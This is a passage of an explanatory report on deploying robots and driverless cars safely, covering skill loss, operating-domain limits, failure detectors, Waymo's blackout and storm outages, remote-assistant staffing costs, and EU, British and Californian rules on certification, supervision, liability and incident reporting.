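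But the same pilots were good at noticing faults. With the warnings off, every pilot remarked on the faulty altimeter and the false airspeed, and 15 of 16 remarked on the faulty heading. They had more trouble diagnosing the faults, and about a third of them did not compare the bad altimeter or heading indicator with a working one nearby. People being questioned by a researcher in a simulator probably expect something to happen, so their alertness is weak evidence of how alert a supervisor would be four hours into an ordinary night shift. Still, the results suggest that a supervisor may need more help diagnosing a fault than noticing it.

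In *The ironies of automation... still going strong at 30?*, Baxter, Rooksby and colleagues (2012) revisited the argument three decades later and used case studies from three fields to identify where the ironies persist.

### Lifts and dishwashers

People have long depended on machines without much harm. Lift attendants have largely disappeared, and few residents of a tower block could repair the lift, yet hardly anybody thinks this is a crisis. One view is therefore that worrying about robots is a prejudice against new machines.

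Using a dishwasher every day creates almost no dependence, because its owner can still wash dishes in the sink and will not forget how.

Lifts do create dependence. If one stops, most people on the third floor can take the stairs, but a wheelchair user on the thirtieth floor is stuck. This is tolerable because lifts seldom stop. The shaft keeps out nearly everything that the lift isn't designed to handle, and when a lift fails, it normally stops and holds its position, so people notice at once. Mechanics get constant practice because there are so many lifts. The attendants left and lost their skill, as the second premise predicts, but none of the remaining exceptions needed an attendant.

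The objection is therefore right that dependence alone does no harm, because the harm also depends on how often the machine stops. A lift that is out of order for four hours twice a year leaves its passengers with only the stairs for eight hours a year. A robot that carried people's shopping upstairs and stopped for four hours twice a week would leave them to carry it themselves for 416 hours a year.

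Some specialised robots are comparable to lifts. A robotic arm bolted to the floor, loading the same part every day, works in surroundings almost as controlled as a lift shaft. The comparison doesn't hold for robots in streets, hospitals and homes, where people keep moving things and a small change can stop the machine. It also doesn't hold if the robot carries on after something has gone wrong, because then nobody knows to use the fallback.

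### Can practice keep the skill alive?

A more serious objection is that skill loss is avoidable. Organisations can make people practise, or keep specialist crews for when the machines fail. There is good evidence that skilled people cope when machines are unreliable. Beane's 2017 doctoral thesis, *Operating in the shadows*, studied surgical teams who normally used well-maintained robots but sometimes had to work with a badly maintained, unreliable one. Patients did just as well with the unreliable robot because the staff did a lot of extra work, which often went unnoticed.

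National records also suggest that most faults do not end in disaster. Robohub's *Beyond safety* (2015) reports 8,061 malfunctions, 1,391 injuries and 144 deaths in American robotic surgery between 2000 and 2013. Even if malfunctions had caused all the deaths, more than 98% of the malfunctions would not have killed anybody.

These crews, however, still had the skills that, according to the argument, will disappear. Many surgeons of that period had learned open surgery before they used a robot. Bainbridge described a similar situation in 1983, when former manual operators were supervising automated plants. She thought the plants depended on skills that later generations of operators could not be expected to have.

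Losing a human skill matters more the longer specialised robots remain the norm. Suppose a profession stops teaching a skill today, its members have 40-year careers and their ages are evenly spread. Three-quarters of the people who have the skill will still be working after ten years, half after twenty and none after forty. If robots learn to handle unusual cases within ten years, the existing experts can deal with those cases until then. If it takes fifty years, somebody has to train successors who will rarely use what they learn.

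Bainbridge suggests letting operators take manual control for a short time in every shift, or use simulators where that is impractical. Half an hour in an eight-hour shift is about 6% of working time, which is small compared with the labour saved if the robot does most of the work. Some operators practised without being asked. She knew of one automated plant where managers had to be present at night to stop the operators from switching the process to manual.

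But practice has to resemble the emergency, which is hard to arrange. Among the 16 pilots, those who said they practised dealing with puzzling instruments in their regular training handled the faults no better than the others. Casner and colleagues suspect that airlines rehearse a few familiar failures and never teach a general method. Surgeons told Beane that simulators include too few of the ways an operation can go wrong, and many public videos show operations in which nothing went wrong. Trainers cannot simulate a fault that nobody has thought of, so Bainbridge recommends teaching general problem-solving strategies. She concludes that the most successful automated systems, which rarely need a person, may need the greatest investment in training.

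A specialist crew gets its practice from real failures because it serves many sites. In the earlier example, a hospital's four surgeons have to finish two operations a year by hand, too few to keep them in practice. A crew serving 50 such hospitals would handle 100 a year. The remote staff who assist driverless taxis also stay in practice by handling problems from many cars.

The crew has to arrive before the loss becomes serious, so the length of the outage matters here too. A mechanic who covers 50 farms can reach a broken milking robot within hours, and the cows will be uncomfortable but alive. Delivery drivers from a neighbouring town can reach Birch the next morning. But a surgical crew an hour away would reach a bleeding patient too late, so every hospital that offers robotic surgery needs its own surgeons who can operate by hand, even if they rarely have to.

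## Deploying robots within their limits

Suppose a hospital buys twelve wheeled robots to carry linen, meals and medicines from its stores to its wards. Its managers have to decide where the robots may go, how to detect that one is in trouble, what it should do then, who takes over its deliveries, and when to let it work somewhere new. Operators of driverless taxis have already faced most of these problems.

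### Writing down the operating domain

Hospitals suit robots fairly well. Bill Ray of the research firm Gartner expects humanoids to find work sooner in healthcare and in "places with space and automated doors", according to TechTarget's *Humanoid robots not quite ready for primetime*. Even in a hospital, a robot is likely to fail outside the work it was trained for, so hospital managers need to state which tasks and places are off limits.

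Each limit in a robot's operating domain needs a number or a yes-or-no test, and a person or a device has to check it. "Indoor use in normal conditions" would be useless as a statement of the domain, because nobody could tell when conditions had stopped being normal.

| Condition | Limit | Check |
|---|---|---|
| Place | Mapped corridors on floors 1 to 4 | The robot compares its laser scan with the map |
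| Free width | At least 1.2 metres | The robot's sensors |
| Floor | Dry | Cleaners close the corridor in the dispatch software before they mop |
| Load | Closed containers up to 40 kg | A scale under the tray |
| Emergencies | No fire alarm | A radio signal from the alarm system |

The cleaners check the floor because a laser scanner may not detect a thin film of water before the robot skids on it, and because they can close the corridor before the robot sets off.

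Waymo's experience in November 2026 shows how much an early check helps. On Wednesday 18 November, a storm dropped 58.7 millimetres of rain on central San Francisco, nearly as much as the city gets in an average November. Waymo followed the storm for hours and reduced its fleet, but did not stop the service until after 11 a.m. Infobae's *Una tormenta histórica inundó San Francisco y dejó robotaxis de Waymo varados* (2026) reports that at least five cars got stuck on flooded streets. Staff tried for half an hour before they managed to move one of them remotely into the right-hand lane. With more storms forecast for the following week, Waymo paused the service at 4 a.m. on the Monday, according to Los Angeles Times' *Waymo pauses service ahead of San Francisco storms* (2026). A limit based on the forecast is easier to follow than one based on the depth of water in front of the car, although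 it also cancels some rides that would have gone well.

### Asking a person when the choice is unclear

A robot can also get into difficulty inside its operating domain. For example, a nurse might tell it to leave a box "at the desk" on a ward with two desks. *Robots That Ask For Help* (Ren, Dixit and colleagues, 2023) introduced KnowNo, a method for deciding when a robot should ask for help. The language models it used are long out of date, but newer detectors still rely on conformal prediction, the branch of statistics that KnowNo used.

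KnowNo has a language model list the possible actions and give each a score, with the scores adding up to 1. Engineers first try this on past cases in which they know the right action, and note the score that the right action received. They then choose a threshold low enough that the right action would nearly always have passed it. For *N* past cases and a tolerated error rate of ε,

threshold = the *k*th lowest score of a right action, where *k* = ε × (*N* + 1), rounded down

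With 19 past cases and a tolerated error rate of 10%, *k* is 2. If the lowest scores given to the right actions were 0.12, 0.25 and 0.31, the threshold is the second lowest, 0.25. The robot keeps every action that scores at least 0.25. It acts if only one remains and asks a person if there are more.

| Action | Score when the nurse names the east desk | Score when the nurse says "the desk" |
|---|---|---|
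| Leave the box at the east desk | 0.80 | 0.55 |
| Leave the box at the west desk | 0.15 | 0.30 |
| Take the box back to the pharmacy | 0.05 | 0.15 |
| What the robot does | Delivers to the east desk | Asks which desk |

If the new case comes from the same source as the 19 old ones, the score of its right action is equally likely to take any of the 20 places in the ranking. It misses the threshold only if it takes one of the two lowest places, which happens 10% of the time. The retained actions therefore include the right one in at least 90% of cases, however bad the language model is.

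That 90% covers all deliveries, including those the robot asks about. If it asks about 60 deliveries in 100, all ten errors could fall among the other 40, and the robot would then be right only 75% of the time when it acted alone.

Nineteen cases are also too few, because an unlucky batch could put the threshold in the wrong place. Ren and colleagues used 400, which took about an hour and a half to label for tasks with a single decision. In one experiment, they set a target of 85% correct choices for a wheeled robot with an arm in an office kitchen. The robot chose correctly 87% of the time with KnowNo, compared with 62% when it never asked for help. With KnowNo it asked in 67% of cases, though the researchers had deliberately made the instructions ambiguous. When they substituted GPT-3.5, which did worse at this kind of question, the robot still met the target but asked in 86% of cases.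 With a weaker model, people therefore spend more time helping, but the robot does not make more wrong choices.

The robot completed only 76% of the kitchen tasks, because the guarantee covers the choice of action and not whether the arm can carry it out. The guarantee also assumes the person gives the right answer.

A more serious weakness is that the guarantee holds only if new cases resemble the calibration cases. Suppose the hospital collected its cases during the day, and the ward closes its east desk at night. The language model may still give the east desk 0.80, so only one action passes the threshold and the robot leaves the medicines at an empty desk without asking anybody. KnowNo works well when instructions are unclear to the model, but it gives no protection when the model is confidently wrong because the ward has changed.

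### Detecting failure inside a robot model

A vision-language-action model produces movements directly, so there may be no list of actions to score. *SAFE* (2025) instead uses the model's internal features, the numbers it computes just before producing a movement. A small second network, trained on successful and failed runs, turns these into a failure score that it updates throughout the run. If the score passes a threshold, the robot stops or a person takes over.

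The threshold is guaranteed to limit the share of successful runs that trigger a false alarm, but again only in conditions like those in the calibration runs. The guarantee doesn't limit the share of failures that the threshold misses. A hospital would probably rather have a limit on missed failures, since a missed failure can leave a patient without medicine, while a false alarm wastes a few minutes.

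A failure detector can be tested by picking a failed run and a successful run at random and checking whether the failed one gets the higher failure score. Guessing would be right half the time. In simulation, one version of *SAFE* was right 81% of the time on tasks it had trained on and 78% on new tasks, where the best older method got 74%. The robot models' own success rates drop from 80–90% to 30–60% on new tasks. The detector's performance therefore drops less than the robot's on new tasks, where detection is needed most, but it still puts more than a fifth of those pairs in the wrong order.

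Failed runs are expensive to collect and sometimes dangerous, so Seligmann, Gospodinov and colleagues (2026), in *VLA-FAIL*, proposed two checks that do without them. One measures how far the model's current internal features are from those it produced on its training data:

*d*² = (*f* − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (*f* − μ)

Here *f* is the list of current features, μ is their average over the training data, and Σ describes how much each feature varies and how the features vary together. For a single feature, *d* is the number of standard deviations from the average. If the feature averaged 10 in training with a standard deviation of 2, a value of 16 gives a *d* of 3.

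The other check compares successive plans, which overlap because the model makes a new plan before the robot has finished the previous one. If the plans keep disagreeing, for example about whether the hand should go to the left or right of a cup, the run is probably failing. VLA-FAIL raises an alarm if either check exceeds its threshold.

The researchers tested the detector on six real tasks with π0.5 and a smaller model, X-VLA. It scored a perfect 1.00 with X-VLA on a kitchen task but only 0.63 with π0.5 on a task with cups. A buyer therefore can't assume that a detector that works for one job will work for another.

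Rajaprakash, Prajapati and colleagues (2026) point out in *SAFECAST* that *SAFE* shares KnowNo's weakness, since its thresholds become unreliable when the calibration runs differ from the robot's actual work. They add clutter to the scene or reword the instruction, run the robot again, and include the results when training and calibrating the detector. On a real arm running π0, this raised the F1 score, which combines the share of alarms that are correct with the share of failures caught, from 0.41 to 0.54.

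Yet a detector that declared every run a failure would have scored 0.73, because well over half of the runs failed. This comparison shows that the improved detector missed many failures, although a detector that always declares failure is useless and the researchers' averages include thresholds that nobody would choose in practice. The added runs also cover only the kinds of change somebody thought to include.

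The hospital should therefore start with simple checks on results that don't depend on how confident the model is, and treat these detectors as an extra. If the tray still weighs 3 kg after a delivery, nobody has taken the medicine. If a four-minute trip has lasted eight minutes, the dispatcher should look at the robot's camera.

### When stopping is unsafe

Stopping in response to an alarm is usually right for a robot arm bolted to a factory floor, but it creates a new danger for many other robots. A car that stops in a junction can block a fire engine. A kitchen robot holding a pan of hot oil can't safely open its hand or stand still for an hour, so it needs to put the pan down first. A hospital robot that stops in a fire doorway prevents the door from closing.

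A minimal risk condition is the stable state that an automated vehicle should reach when it can't finish its trip. Smith, in *On Waymo's Traffic Jams*, argues that the definition needs a minimum standard. He thinks that a car that simply pauses in a live lane, in a way a human driver would not, doesn't meet that standard and should count as a less autonomous kind of vehicle.

Stopping safely is hardest for walking robots, a problem Brooks has raised about humanoids working near people. A humanoid stays upright by constantly adjusting its joints, so an emergency stop that cuts the power makes it fall. If it weighs 60 kg and its centre of mass drops by 0.8 metres, it lands with as much energy as a 10 kg weight dropped from 4.8 metres. A robot with the same proportions but twice the height would weigh eight times as much and fall twice as far, so its fall would release sixteen times the energy.

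A humanoid could use reserve power to crouch before it shuts down, but crouching takes time and working leg motors, and a faulty motor may be why it is shutting down. Keeping people several metres away works in a fenced factory cell but hardly at all on a ward. The hospital doesn't need legged robots in its corridors, so it can avoid the problem by buying wheeled ones.

Its wheeled robots still need somewhere to stop. The managers could mark a parking bay in every corridor, away from doors and lifts, and have a robot in trouble roll slowly to the nearest one if its sensors show a clear path. If the sensors have failed, it should stop where it is and sound a buzzer. A nurse should then be able to release the brakes with a handle and push it aside. Emergency crews in San Francisco had no such simple method when they struggled to move stalled Waymo cars, as KTVU's *Waymo faces scrutiny in San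 Francisco over past failures* reports.

### When every robot needs help at once

The staffing rule bases the number of helpers on the average amount of help needed. A thousand robots that each need two minutes of help an hour create 2,000 minutes of work, enough to keep about 33 people busy. If all thousand need help at the same moment, those 33 people take an hour to help them all, and the average robot waits half an hour.

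time to answer everyone = robots asking × minutes per answer ÷ people

On 20 December 2025, a fire at a substation cut power to about 30% of San Francisco. *WTF happened to Waymo during the blackout?* (Mondros and Harrison-Caldwell, 2025) puts Waymo's fleet there at 800 to 1,000 cars. Waymo programs them to treat a dark traffic signal as a junction where everybody stops and takes turns. The company says in *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) that its cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals this way. But the cars sometimes request confirmation from a person before proceeding, and so many requests came at once that a backlog built up.

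The cars stopped for two minutes or more nearly 1,600 times, according to ABC7 News' *San Francisco leaders press Waymo on stalled robotaxis during December power outage*. SFCTA, the county's transportation authority, reports over 1,500 stalled robotaxis, but that is more than the whole fleet, so it presumably counted each stoppage as a separate car. People had to retrieve vehicles by hand at least 63 times. Stalled cars delayed an ambulance for 40 minutes and obstructed firefighters heading to two fires, including the one at the substation. The city's dispatchers called Waymo's hotline 31 times, and KTVU reports a wait of 53 minutes on one call.

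A single burst of requests can hardly explain delays this long. Waymo's agents usually handle a request in seconds. At 30 seconds each, the 70 or so agents Waymo had on duty worldwide two months later could have answered 1,000 cars in about seven minutes, if no other city needed them. Many cars presumably sent another request at the next dark junction. Smith also suggests that mobile networks may have failed, that cars may have rejected the advice they got, and that Waymo may have prioritised requests badly. He noticed robotaxis blocking other robotaxis, and answering a blocked car's request doesn't help until somebody frees the car blocking it.

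Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025) reports that the phone networks failed in places. Philip Koopman, an expert on driverless cars at Carnegie Mellon, told Fortune (2025) that Waymo's trouble looked like an "operational management failure" rather than a fault in the cars' software. He thought Waymo should have suspended the service as soon as its cars began having trouble. It did so only later, sending the cars to park and then returning them to their depots in waves.

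Other fleets have since stopped for different reasons. More than 100 of Baidu's robotaxis halted in the Chinese city of Wuhan because of what police called a "system malfunction", according to the Los Angeles Times' *Passengers stranded in moving traffic after robotaxi outage in China's Wuhan* (2026). Some passengers were afraid to get out because their car had stopped in the middle lane of an elevated ring road. One read on a screen that staff should arrive within five minutes, but nobody came. If the driving system has failed, extra people to advise it won't help, so the company needs people who can reach the cars. Clark's *Fourth Of July Gridlock Killed Waymo's High-Tech Self-Driving Cars* (2026) describes how holiday gridlock on 4 July 2026 stranded about a dozen Waymo cars, some with flat batteries.

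When many robots stop for the same reason, a single response may be enough for all of them. Waymo responded to the blackout by sending its cars information about regional power cuts, so that they can cross junctions where the traffic lights are out with less need for confirmation. Similarly, if the hospital's lifts fail, its dispatcher should be able to park all twelve robots with one command instead of handling a separate query from each about a door that hasn't opened.

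### What each remedy costs

Hiring enough people to handle a burst is very expensive. The table continues the example of 1,000 robots that each need two minutes of help an hour.

| People on duty | Share of a normal hour they are busy | Time to answer if every robot asks at once |
|---|---|---|
| 34 | 98% | 59 minutes |
| 50 | 67% | 40 minutes |
| 100 | 33% | 20 minutes |
| 400 | 8% | 5 minutes |

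At an assumed wage of $15 an hour, going from 34 people to 400 around the clock would cost about $48 million a year, or $48,000 per robot, and few robots bring in that much. *Beyond Safety Drivers* (Daw, 2019) gives a method for choosing a staffing level in between. It calculates the probability that requests arriving in large batches will exceed the staff's capacity, so a company can decide how often it will tolerate a backlog and hire accordingly. A supplier can also share staff among distant cities, because a power cut in San Francisco doesn't affect Phoenix, though a bad software update might affect both.

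These figures apply when people only give the robots advice. Driving the robots remotely takes far more staff, because each driver is busy for the whole trip. *An Agent-Based Discrete Event Simulation of Teleoperated Driving in Freight Transport Operations* (2023) found that losses from waiting rose steeply when there were fewer than 0.6 operators per truck. At that ratio, a fleet of 1,000 trucks would need 600 operators on duty.

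To keep going when the network fails, a robot has to carry its own map and enough computing power to finish its trip. This is practical for a delivery cart but much harder for a robot that relies on a large model running in a data centre. The hospital also needs another way to reach a disconnected robot in an emergency, such as a direct radio signal from the fire alarm. An executive at Cisco, which sells network equipment, told TechTarget that even short network disruptions can stop a robot's work. He has a commercial interest in saying so, but the blackout supports his claim.

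Buying from two suppliers protects against a fault in one supplier's system. Suppose each system is down on 1% of days, independently of the other. With one supplier, the hospital loses all twelve robots on three or four days a year. With six robots from each of two suppliers, it loses half of them on about seven days a year and all of them on about one day in 27 years. But it has to train staff on two machines, stock two sets of parts and connect both systems to its lifts. If both systems rely on the same hospital Wi-Fi, their outages are not independent, and the hospital will lose all twelve robots more often than this estimate suggests.

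Porters are the only backup that works whatever causes the robots to fail, if they still know the routes and procedures. If the robots make 480 deliveries a day and each would take a porter 15 minutes, replacing the robots completely would take five porters on duty around the clock. At an assumed $20 an hour, that would cost $876,000 a year. But perhaps only 40 of the deliveries are urgent, such as blood or antibiotics. One porter on duty around the clock could handle those for about $175,000 a year, using less than half of each shift on average and leaving the rest for other work.

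| Remedy | Many requests at once | Network failure | Fault in one maker's system | Lifts out of order |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spare remote staff | Helps | No help | Seldom helps | No help |
| Operation without a network | No help | Helps | No help | No help |
| Two suppliers | Helps if only one make is affected | No help if they share it | Saves half the fleet | No help |
| Porters | Helps | Helps | Helps | Helps, by the stairs |

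### Accepting some outages

Preventing every outage would cost more than many outages do. 

A four-hour failure of all twelve robots would delay about 80 deliveries, most of which, such as clean sheets, can wait until the afternoon. If the porter covers the seven or so urgent ones and each of the others costs $20 in delay, the loss is about $1,460. Even if this happened every month, the hospital would lose less than $18,000 a year, while the four extra porters who could prevent that loss would cost about $700,000.

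Other transport services already limit when they run. San Francisco's rail lines also cut back during the blackout, according to Axios, and passengers expect trains to stop in some storms. When Waymo paused service before the November storms, its riders had to travel another way, but its cars did not block streets that emergency crews needed.

The argument holds only if the people who bear the loss chose the robot or agreed to the risk. In the December blackout, much of the loss fell on an ambulance crew and two fire crews, who had no say in how many helpers Waymo employed. Smith goes further, saying that first responders are in effect subsidising automated vehicles. An outage is also harder to accept when people have no alternative. A city that relied on robotaxis for evacuation could not switch them off during a flood.

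### Widening the domain

After a few good months, the managers will want to send the robots into a new wing. The robots' record in the old wing is weak evidence that they will work well in the new one, which may have heavier doors, narrower corridors and more visitors. The managers need results from trips in the new wing, at first with a porter walking behind to count every intervention.

The number of trips needed depends on how rare failures have to be. If the true failure rate is *p*, the chance of *n* trips in a row without a failure is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. For a rate of 1%, this falls below 5% after about 300 trips, so 300 trips without a failure support the claim, with 95% confidence, that the rate is below 1%. The same claim for 0.1% takes about 3,000 trips, or 75 days at 40 trips a day. If one trip fails, the 1% claim needs about 475 trips in total.

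The trips must also include difficult conditions. Three thousand daytime trips give little evidence of how well the robots work at night, when the lights are dim and cleaners leave equipment in the corridors. In tests of robot models, two changes together did more harm than expected from their separate effects, so the hospital should test each change alone and also test the new wing at night.

Waymo's record on freeways shows why a software fix needs the same treatment. In May 2026, the company withdrew its cars from freeways nationwide after they repeatedly drove into closed construction zones. Hatlestad (2026) reports in *Robotaxis Mask the Symptom. Our Cities Need the Cure* that three cars later drove into another active closure, on U.S. 101. She is a climate campaigner who opposes the expansion of robotaxis, but the Los Angeles Times confirms that California's Department of Motor Vehicles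 barred Waymo from the state's freeways in November and that the company then left freeways in every state.

Flooding followed a similar course. Engadget's *Waymo pauses service in San Francisco after robotaxis get stuck* (2026) reports that Waymo recalled nearly 4,000 cars in May and updated their software, but one later drove into a flooded street in Atlanta. In San Francisco that November, some cars stopped at the water and blocked a junction. The update may have replaced one failure with a less dangerous one, which would be progress, but the cars in both cities still could not finish their trips.

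The hospital should therefore decide in advance when to reduce the area where the robots work, as well as when to expand it. For example, if the robots block two fire doors in a month, the hospital could move them back to the old wing until somebody has found the cause, changed the software and repeated the 300 trips. Waymo will need to make a similar decision about snow for its Denver service, which began in September, because it is still testing its cars in winter conditions.

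## Rules and independent tests for robots

A hospital can decide where its delivery robots may go, but it can't check everything their maker claims. The law settles what the maker must prove before selling them, who must supervise them, and who pays if one injures a patient. Lawmakers have treated machines and driverless vehicles quite differently on each point.

### What makers must show before release

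The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230*, usually called the Machinery Regulation, applies from 20 January 2027. It defines a machine as parts, at least one of which moves, joined "for a specific application". Before selling a machine, the maker must work out its limits, including its intended use and any easily predicted misuse. The maker then lists the hazards, estimates how likely and how severe each injury would be, and removes or reduces the risks.

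This is manageable for a towel-folding arm at a fixed table. It is much harder for a humanoid sold for "household chores", because carrying a kettle and carrying a bag of broken glass involve different hazards, and the list of chores is open-ended. The regulation might not cover some home robots, because it excludes domestic appliances that fall under European laws on electrical or radio equipment.

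Makers can certify most machines themselves, but an outside body has to assess a machine-learning system with "self-evolving behaviour" if it performs a safety function, such as detecting a person and stopping the arm. A network that only decides how to fold a towel needs no such assessment if a separate laser scanner protects people. The regulation aims to prevent injuries, so a robot that stopped safely every ten minutes could still comply, and a laundry would need a different test to find out whether the robot could do its job.

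The regulation doesn't define "self-evolving behaviour". Intertek (2025), a testing company, argues that the term covers far more than many technologists would assume. An engineer might apply it only to robots that keep learning after they are sold, which would exclude a robot whose network the maker trains once and then freezes. Intertek sells assessments, so it benefits from a broad reading, but makers have good reason to want the question settled.

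### When an update adds a task

Suppose the hospital's robots receive an update that lets them carry bowls of hot soup. Under the Machinery Regulation, the control system of a self-evolving machine must keep it within its "defined task and movement space". This rule helps only if the maker defined the task narrowly, because a task defined as "carrying containers" might already include carrying soup.

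Anyone who makes a "substantial modification" to a machine can become responsible for certifying it again. A change counts as substantial only if the original maker did not foresee or plan it and it creates a hazard or increases a risk. It must also require either new guards or protective devices that involve changing the safety controls, or extra measures to keep the machine stable or strong.

Many updates would fail at least one of these conditions. If the maker planned the soup update from the start, it isn't a substantial modification, although the original assessment should have covered the foreseeable risk of scalding. If the maker didn't plan it, the remedy might be to make the robot drive more slowly, which is arguably neither a guard nor a protective device. The definition suits physical changes, such as fitting a stronger motor to a press, better than updates that teach a robot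 new jobs.

The regulation makes updates easier to trace. A machine must be able to identify the software it needs to operate safely, and a log must show for five years which versions of its safety software have been installed. An investigator could therefore check whether a robot began hitting doors after a particular update.

Makers had also expected to comply with the EU's AI Act. In July 2026, the EU's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) exempted machinery from most of that act. The European Commission must instead add equivalent requirements for high-risk AI to the Machinery Regulation, to apply by 2 August 2028. These must reflect several of the AI Act's rules, including those on monitoring products after sale and reporting serious incidents. EUROGIP's *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230* explains that makers will face one assessment instead of two, but that the effect depends on the requirements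 the Commission writes.

Industry groups asked to postpone the Machinery Regulation's own AI provisions by at least 24 months, according to IBF Solutions, a machine-safety consultancy. The starting date is still 20 January 2027, according to a Northern Ireland Assembly note on the July law. Makers may therefore work under the new machinery rules for about 18 months without the additional AI requirements. The law firm Taylor Wessing (2026) advises them to avoid liability in the meantime by basing their risk assessments on current technical standards and the state of science.

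### Standards for robots that can fall over

Technical standards turn broad legal duties into things an engineer can measure. The main standard for industrial robots, ISO 10218, has a new edition from 2025. According to *ISO 25785 Humanoid Safety Standards*, from the anonymous website Humanoid Liability, the new edition absorbed an earlier document on robots that work beside people and replaced the word "cobot" with "collaborative applications". The new term makes sense because an arm that is safe when it hands over a sponge may be dangerous when it hands over a knife.

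BSI, the British standards body, notes that ISO 10218 does not cover the risks of a robot moving around. ISO, the international standards organisation, is preparing ISO 25785-1 for industrial robots that fall over if they lose power. The draft, which was still at committee stage in mid-2026, covers only workplaces that exclude or restrict the public. A later part will cover fitting the robots into a particular workplace.

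If the hospital bought a humanoid, the draft could cover it in the basement laundry but not on a ward full of visitors. The relevant standard on the ward would probably be ISO 13482 for service robots, a new edition of which is in ISO's final approval stage. ISO is also drafting requirements common to industrial and service robots, which could reduce the difference between the rules for the basement and the ward. In *The Future of Humanoid Standards*, Prather argues that the existing standards suit static, isolated machines and overlook the risks of balancing and of untrained users.

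China released a national standard system for humanoid robots in February 2026. Xinhua's *China releases national standard system for humanoid robotics and embodied AI* (2026) lists six parts, ranging from computing and limbs to safety and ethics, and says more than 120 organisations contributed. SESEC's *China’s First Standards System for Humanoid Robots and Embodied Intelligence* describes the system as a high-level framework. A framework can show which standards the country needs, but a buyer also needs the individual standards, with their test methods and pass marks.

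### How vehicle law differs

Driverless cars all do the same job, so regulators can license them for particular places and conditions. California's Department of Motor Vehicles issued new rules in April 2026. According to the California State Assembly's *Overview of the Department of Motor Vehicle’s April 2026 Autonomous Vehicle Regulations* (2026), an ordinary car must cover 50,000 miles with a test driver before it can get a permit to drive without one. A heavy truck must cover 500,000 miles with a test driver, then another 500,000 miles without one before commercial use. Companies must also supply a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that the vehicle is safe enough, according to Covington's *California's New AV Rules Open Door to Heavy-Duty Deployment* (2026).

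The mileage requirements can rule out only fairly frequent failures. If a car covers 50,000 miles without a serious crash, it is possible to say with 95% confidence that it averages fewer than one such crash per 16,700 miles. Americans drive roughly 3.2 trillion miles a year and about 40,000 of them die in crashes, or about one death per 80 million miles. The required testing is therefore too short for a company to prove that its cars are less deadly than human drivers.

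The DMV can also restrict where, when and in what weather a company's cars drive, or how many it runs, once they are on the road. Before the new rules, its only formal options were to suspend or revoke a permit. When cars from the robotaxi company Cruise repeatedly blocked streets in 2023, officials had to persuade the company to halve its fleet voluntarily.

Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 goes further in naming who is responsible. The government can authorise a vehicle to drive itself in stated locations and circumstances if it is at least as safe as careful and competent human drivers. A named company, the "authorised self-driving entity", must make sure that the vehicle continues to meet this standard, even if the company changes the software after approval. The government plans to bring the full system into force in the second half of 2027.

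Copying this for every robot would be impractical. A regulator that licensed towel folding, soup delivery and shelf stocking separately would need experts in thousands of jobs, many of them done on private premises. It could still license a few kinds of work that expose strangers to the robot, such as deliveries on pavements or patient transport in hospitals.

### Who must supervise a working robot

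People are poor at watching a machine that rarely fails, and under the Machinery Regulation makers must avoid "monitoring that requires lengthy concentration". For autonomous mobile machines, the regulation provides for a remote supervisor who receives alerts. The supervisor may only stop the machine, start it or move it to a safe position, and must be able to see the machine and its working area, directly or on a screen.

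These limits prevent a distant person from ordering a robot to do something dangerous. They also allow little of the remote help that robot companies now use. A specialist who takes over a robot to straighten a badly folded shirt is doing more than supervising, so the maker would have to justify that work under the rules for remote control.

The regulation also requires that a machine with a supervisory function be unable to operate when that function is inactive. If the hospital's network failed, its robots might all have to stop, even if each had a map and enough computing power to finish its delivery. Another provision requires that a lost connection not create a hazard, so the robots would still need a safe way to stop. A rule that let a robot finish a short, low-risk trip unsupervised would cause less disruption and might be just as safe.

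California allows remote staff to do more, including driving the vehicle or giving it a new goal. Remote drivers and remote assistants need training and a valid driving licence, which can be foreign, and must be able to immobilise the vehicle. Remote drivers of heavy trucks may drive for at most 11 hours within a 14-hour shift, but remote drivers of other vehicles have no such limit.

Since 1 July 2026, companies have had to answer calls from emergency crews within 30 seconds, but the Assembly's account mentions no minimum number of assistants per car. The 30-second rule is a sensible response to the trouble dispatchers had reaching Waymo during the San Francisco blackout. However, a company could meet it by hiring more people to answer phones, without moving its cars out of the way. Emergency crews would benefit more from a limit on how long a car may block them.

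### Who answers for a failure

Suppose a hospital robot tips over while turning a corner and breaks a visitor's foot. The maker may have fitted weak wheels, another firm may have trained the robot's model badly, or the installer may have set the speed too high. The hospital may have ignored a wet floor, or a remote assistant may have approved a bad route. The visitor can hardly be expected to work out who was at fault.

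British law avoids much of this problem for cars. The insurer compensates people injured by an insured car that was driving itself, and can then recover the money from whoever caused the accident. The person in the driving seat generally can't be prosecuted for how the car drove. A hospital could get a similar result by requiring one supplier to accept all claims and settle with the others afterwards.

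A new European directive on defective products covers products sold from 9 December 2026. It treats software as a product and can make a manufacturer liable without proof of negligence, even if the defect came from a later update that the manufacturer controlled. The injured person still has to show that the product was defective and that the defect caused the injury, although courts can presume these in some technically complex cases. The directive compensates people for injury and certain kinds of damage, not for poor service, so if a robot takes twice as long to deliver the linen, the hospital has to rely on its contract.

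California police can issue a notice of noncompliance when a driverless car appears to break a traffic law. The manufacturer must pass the notice to the DMV within 72 hours, or within 24 if the officer reports a danger. The rules specify no penalty, and because the officer doesn't have to send the DMV a copy, the DMV relies mainly on manufacturers to report their own cars' apparent violations.

Relying on a company's account of a crash is risky, so a regulator also needs the original recording. In October 2023, another driver hit a pedestrian and knocked her into the path of a Cruise car, which stopped and then dragged her 20 feet. According to the Assembly, the DMV revoked Cruise's permit after claims that the company had shown officials the video but paused it before the dragging.

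### Reporting failures after release

American companies must report driverless-car crashes to the federal road-safety agency, NHTSA. They reported 927 in the 12 months before the Assembly's June 2026 hearing. Judging the risk also requires knowing how many miles the cars drove, which companies in California now have to report too.

California has stopped asking for disengagement reports, which recorded when a car's self-driving mode shut off or a test driver had to take over. Companies must instead report system failures, hard braking during testing, and immobilisations, among other things. An immobilisation report includes how long the car was stopped and whether it blocked an emergency vehicle or stood on railway tracks.

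However, a stop counts as an immobilisation only if the car blocks a traffic lane and somebody has to retrieve it or drive it away, in person or remotely. If the car continues after a remote assistant's advice, the stop doesn't count, however long it lasted. Most of the stops in the San Francisco blackout might therefore never have appeared in the reports, because people are known to have retrieved only a small fraction of the cars by hand.

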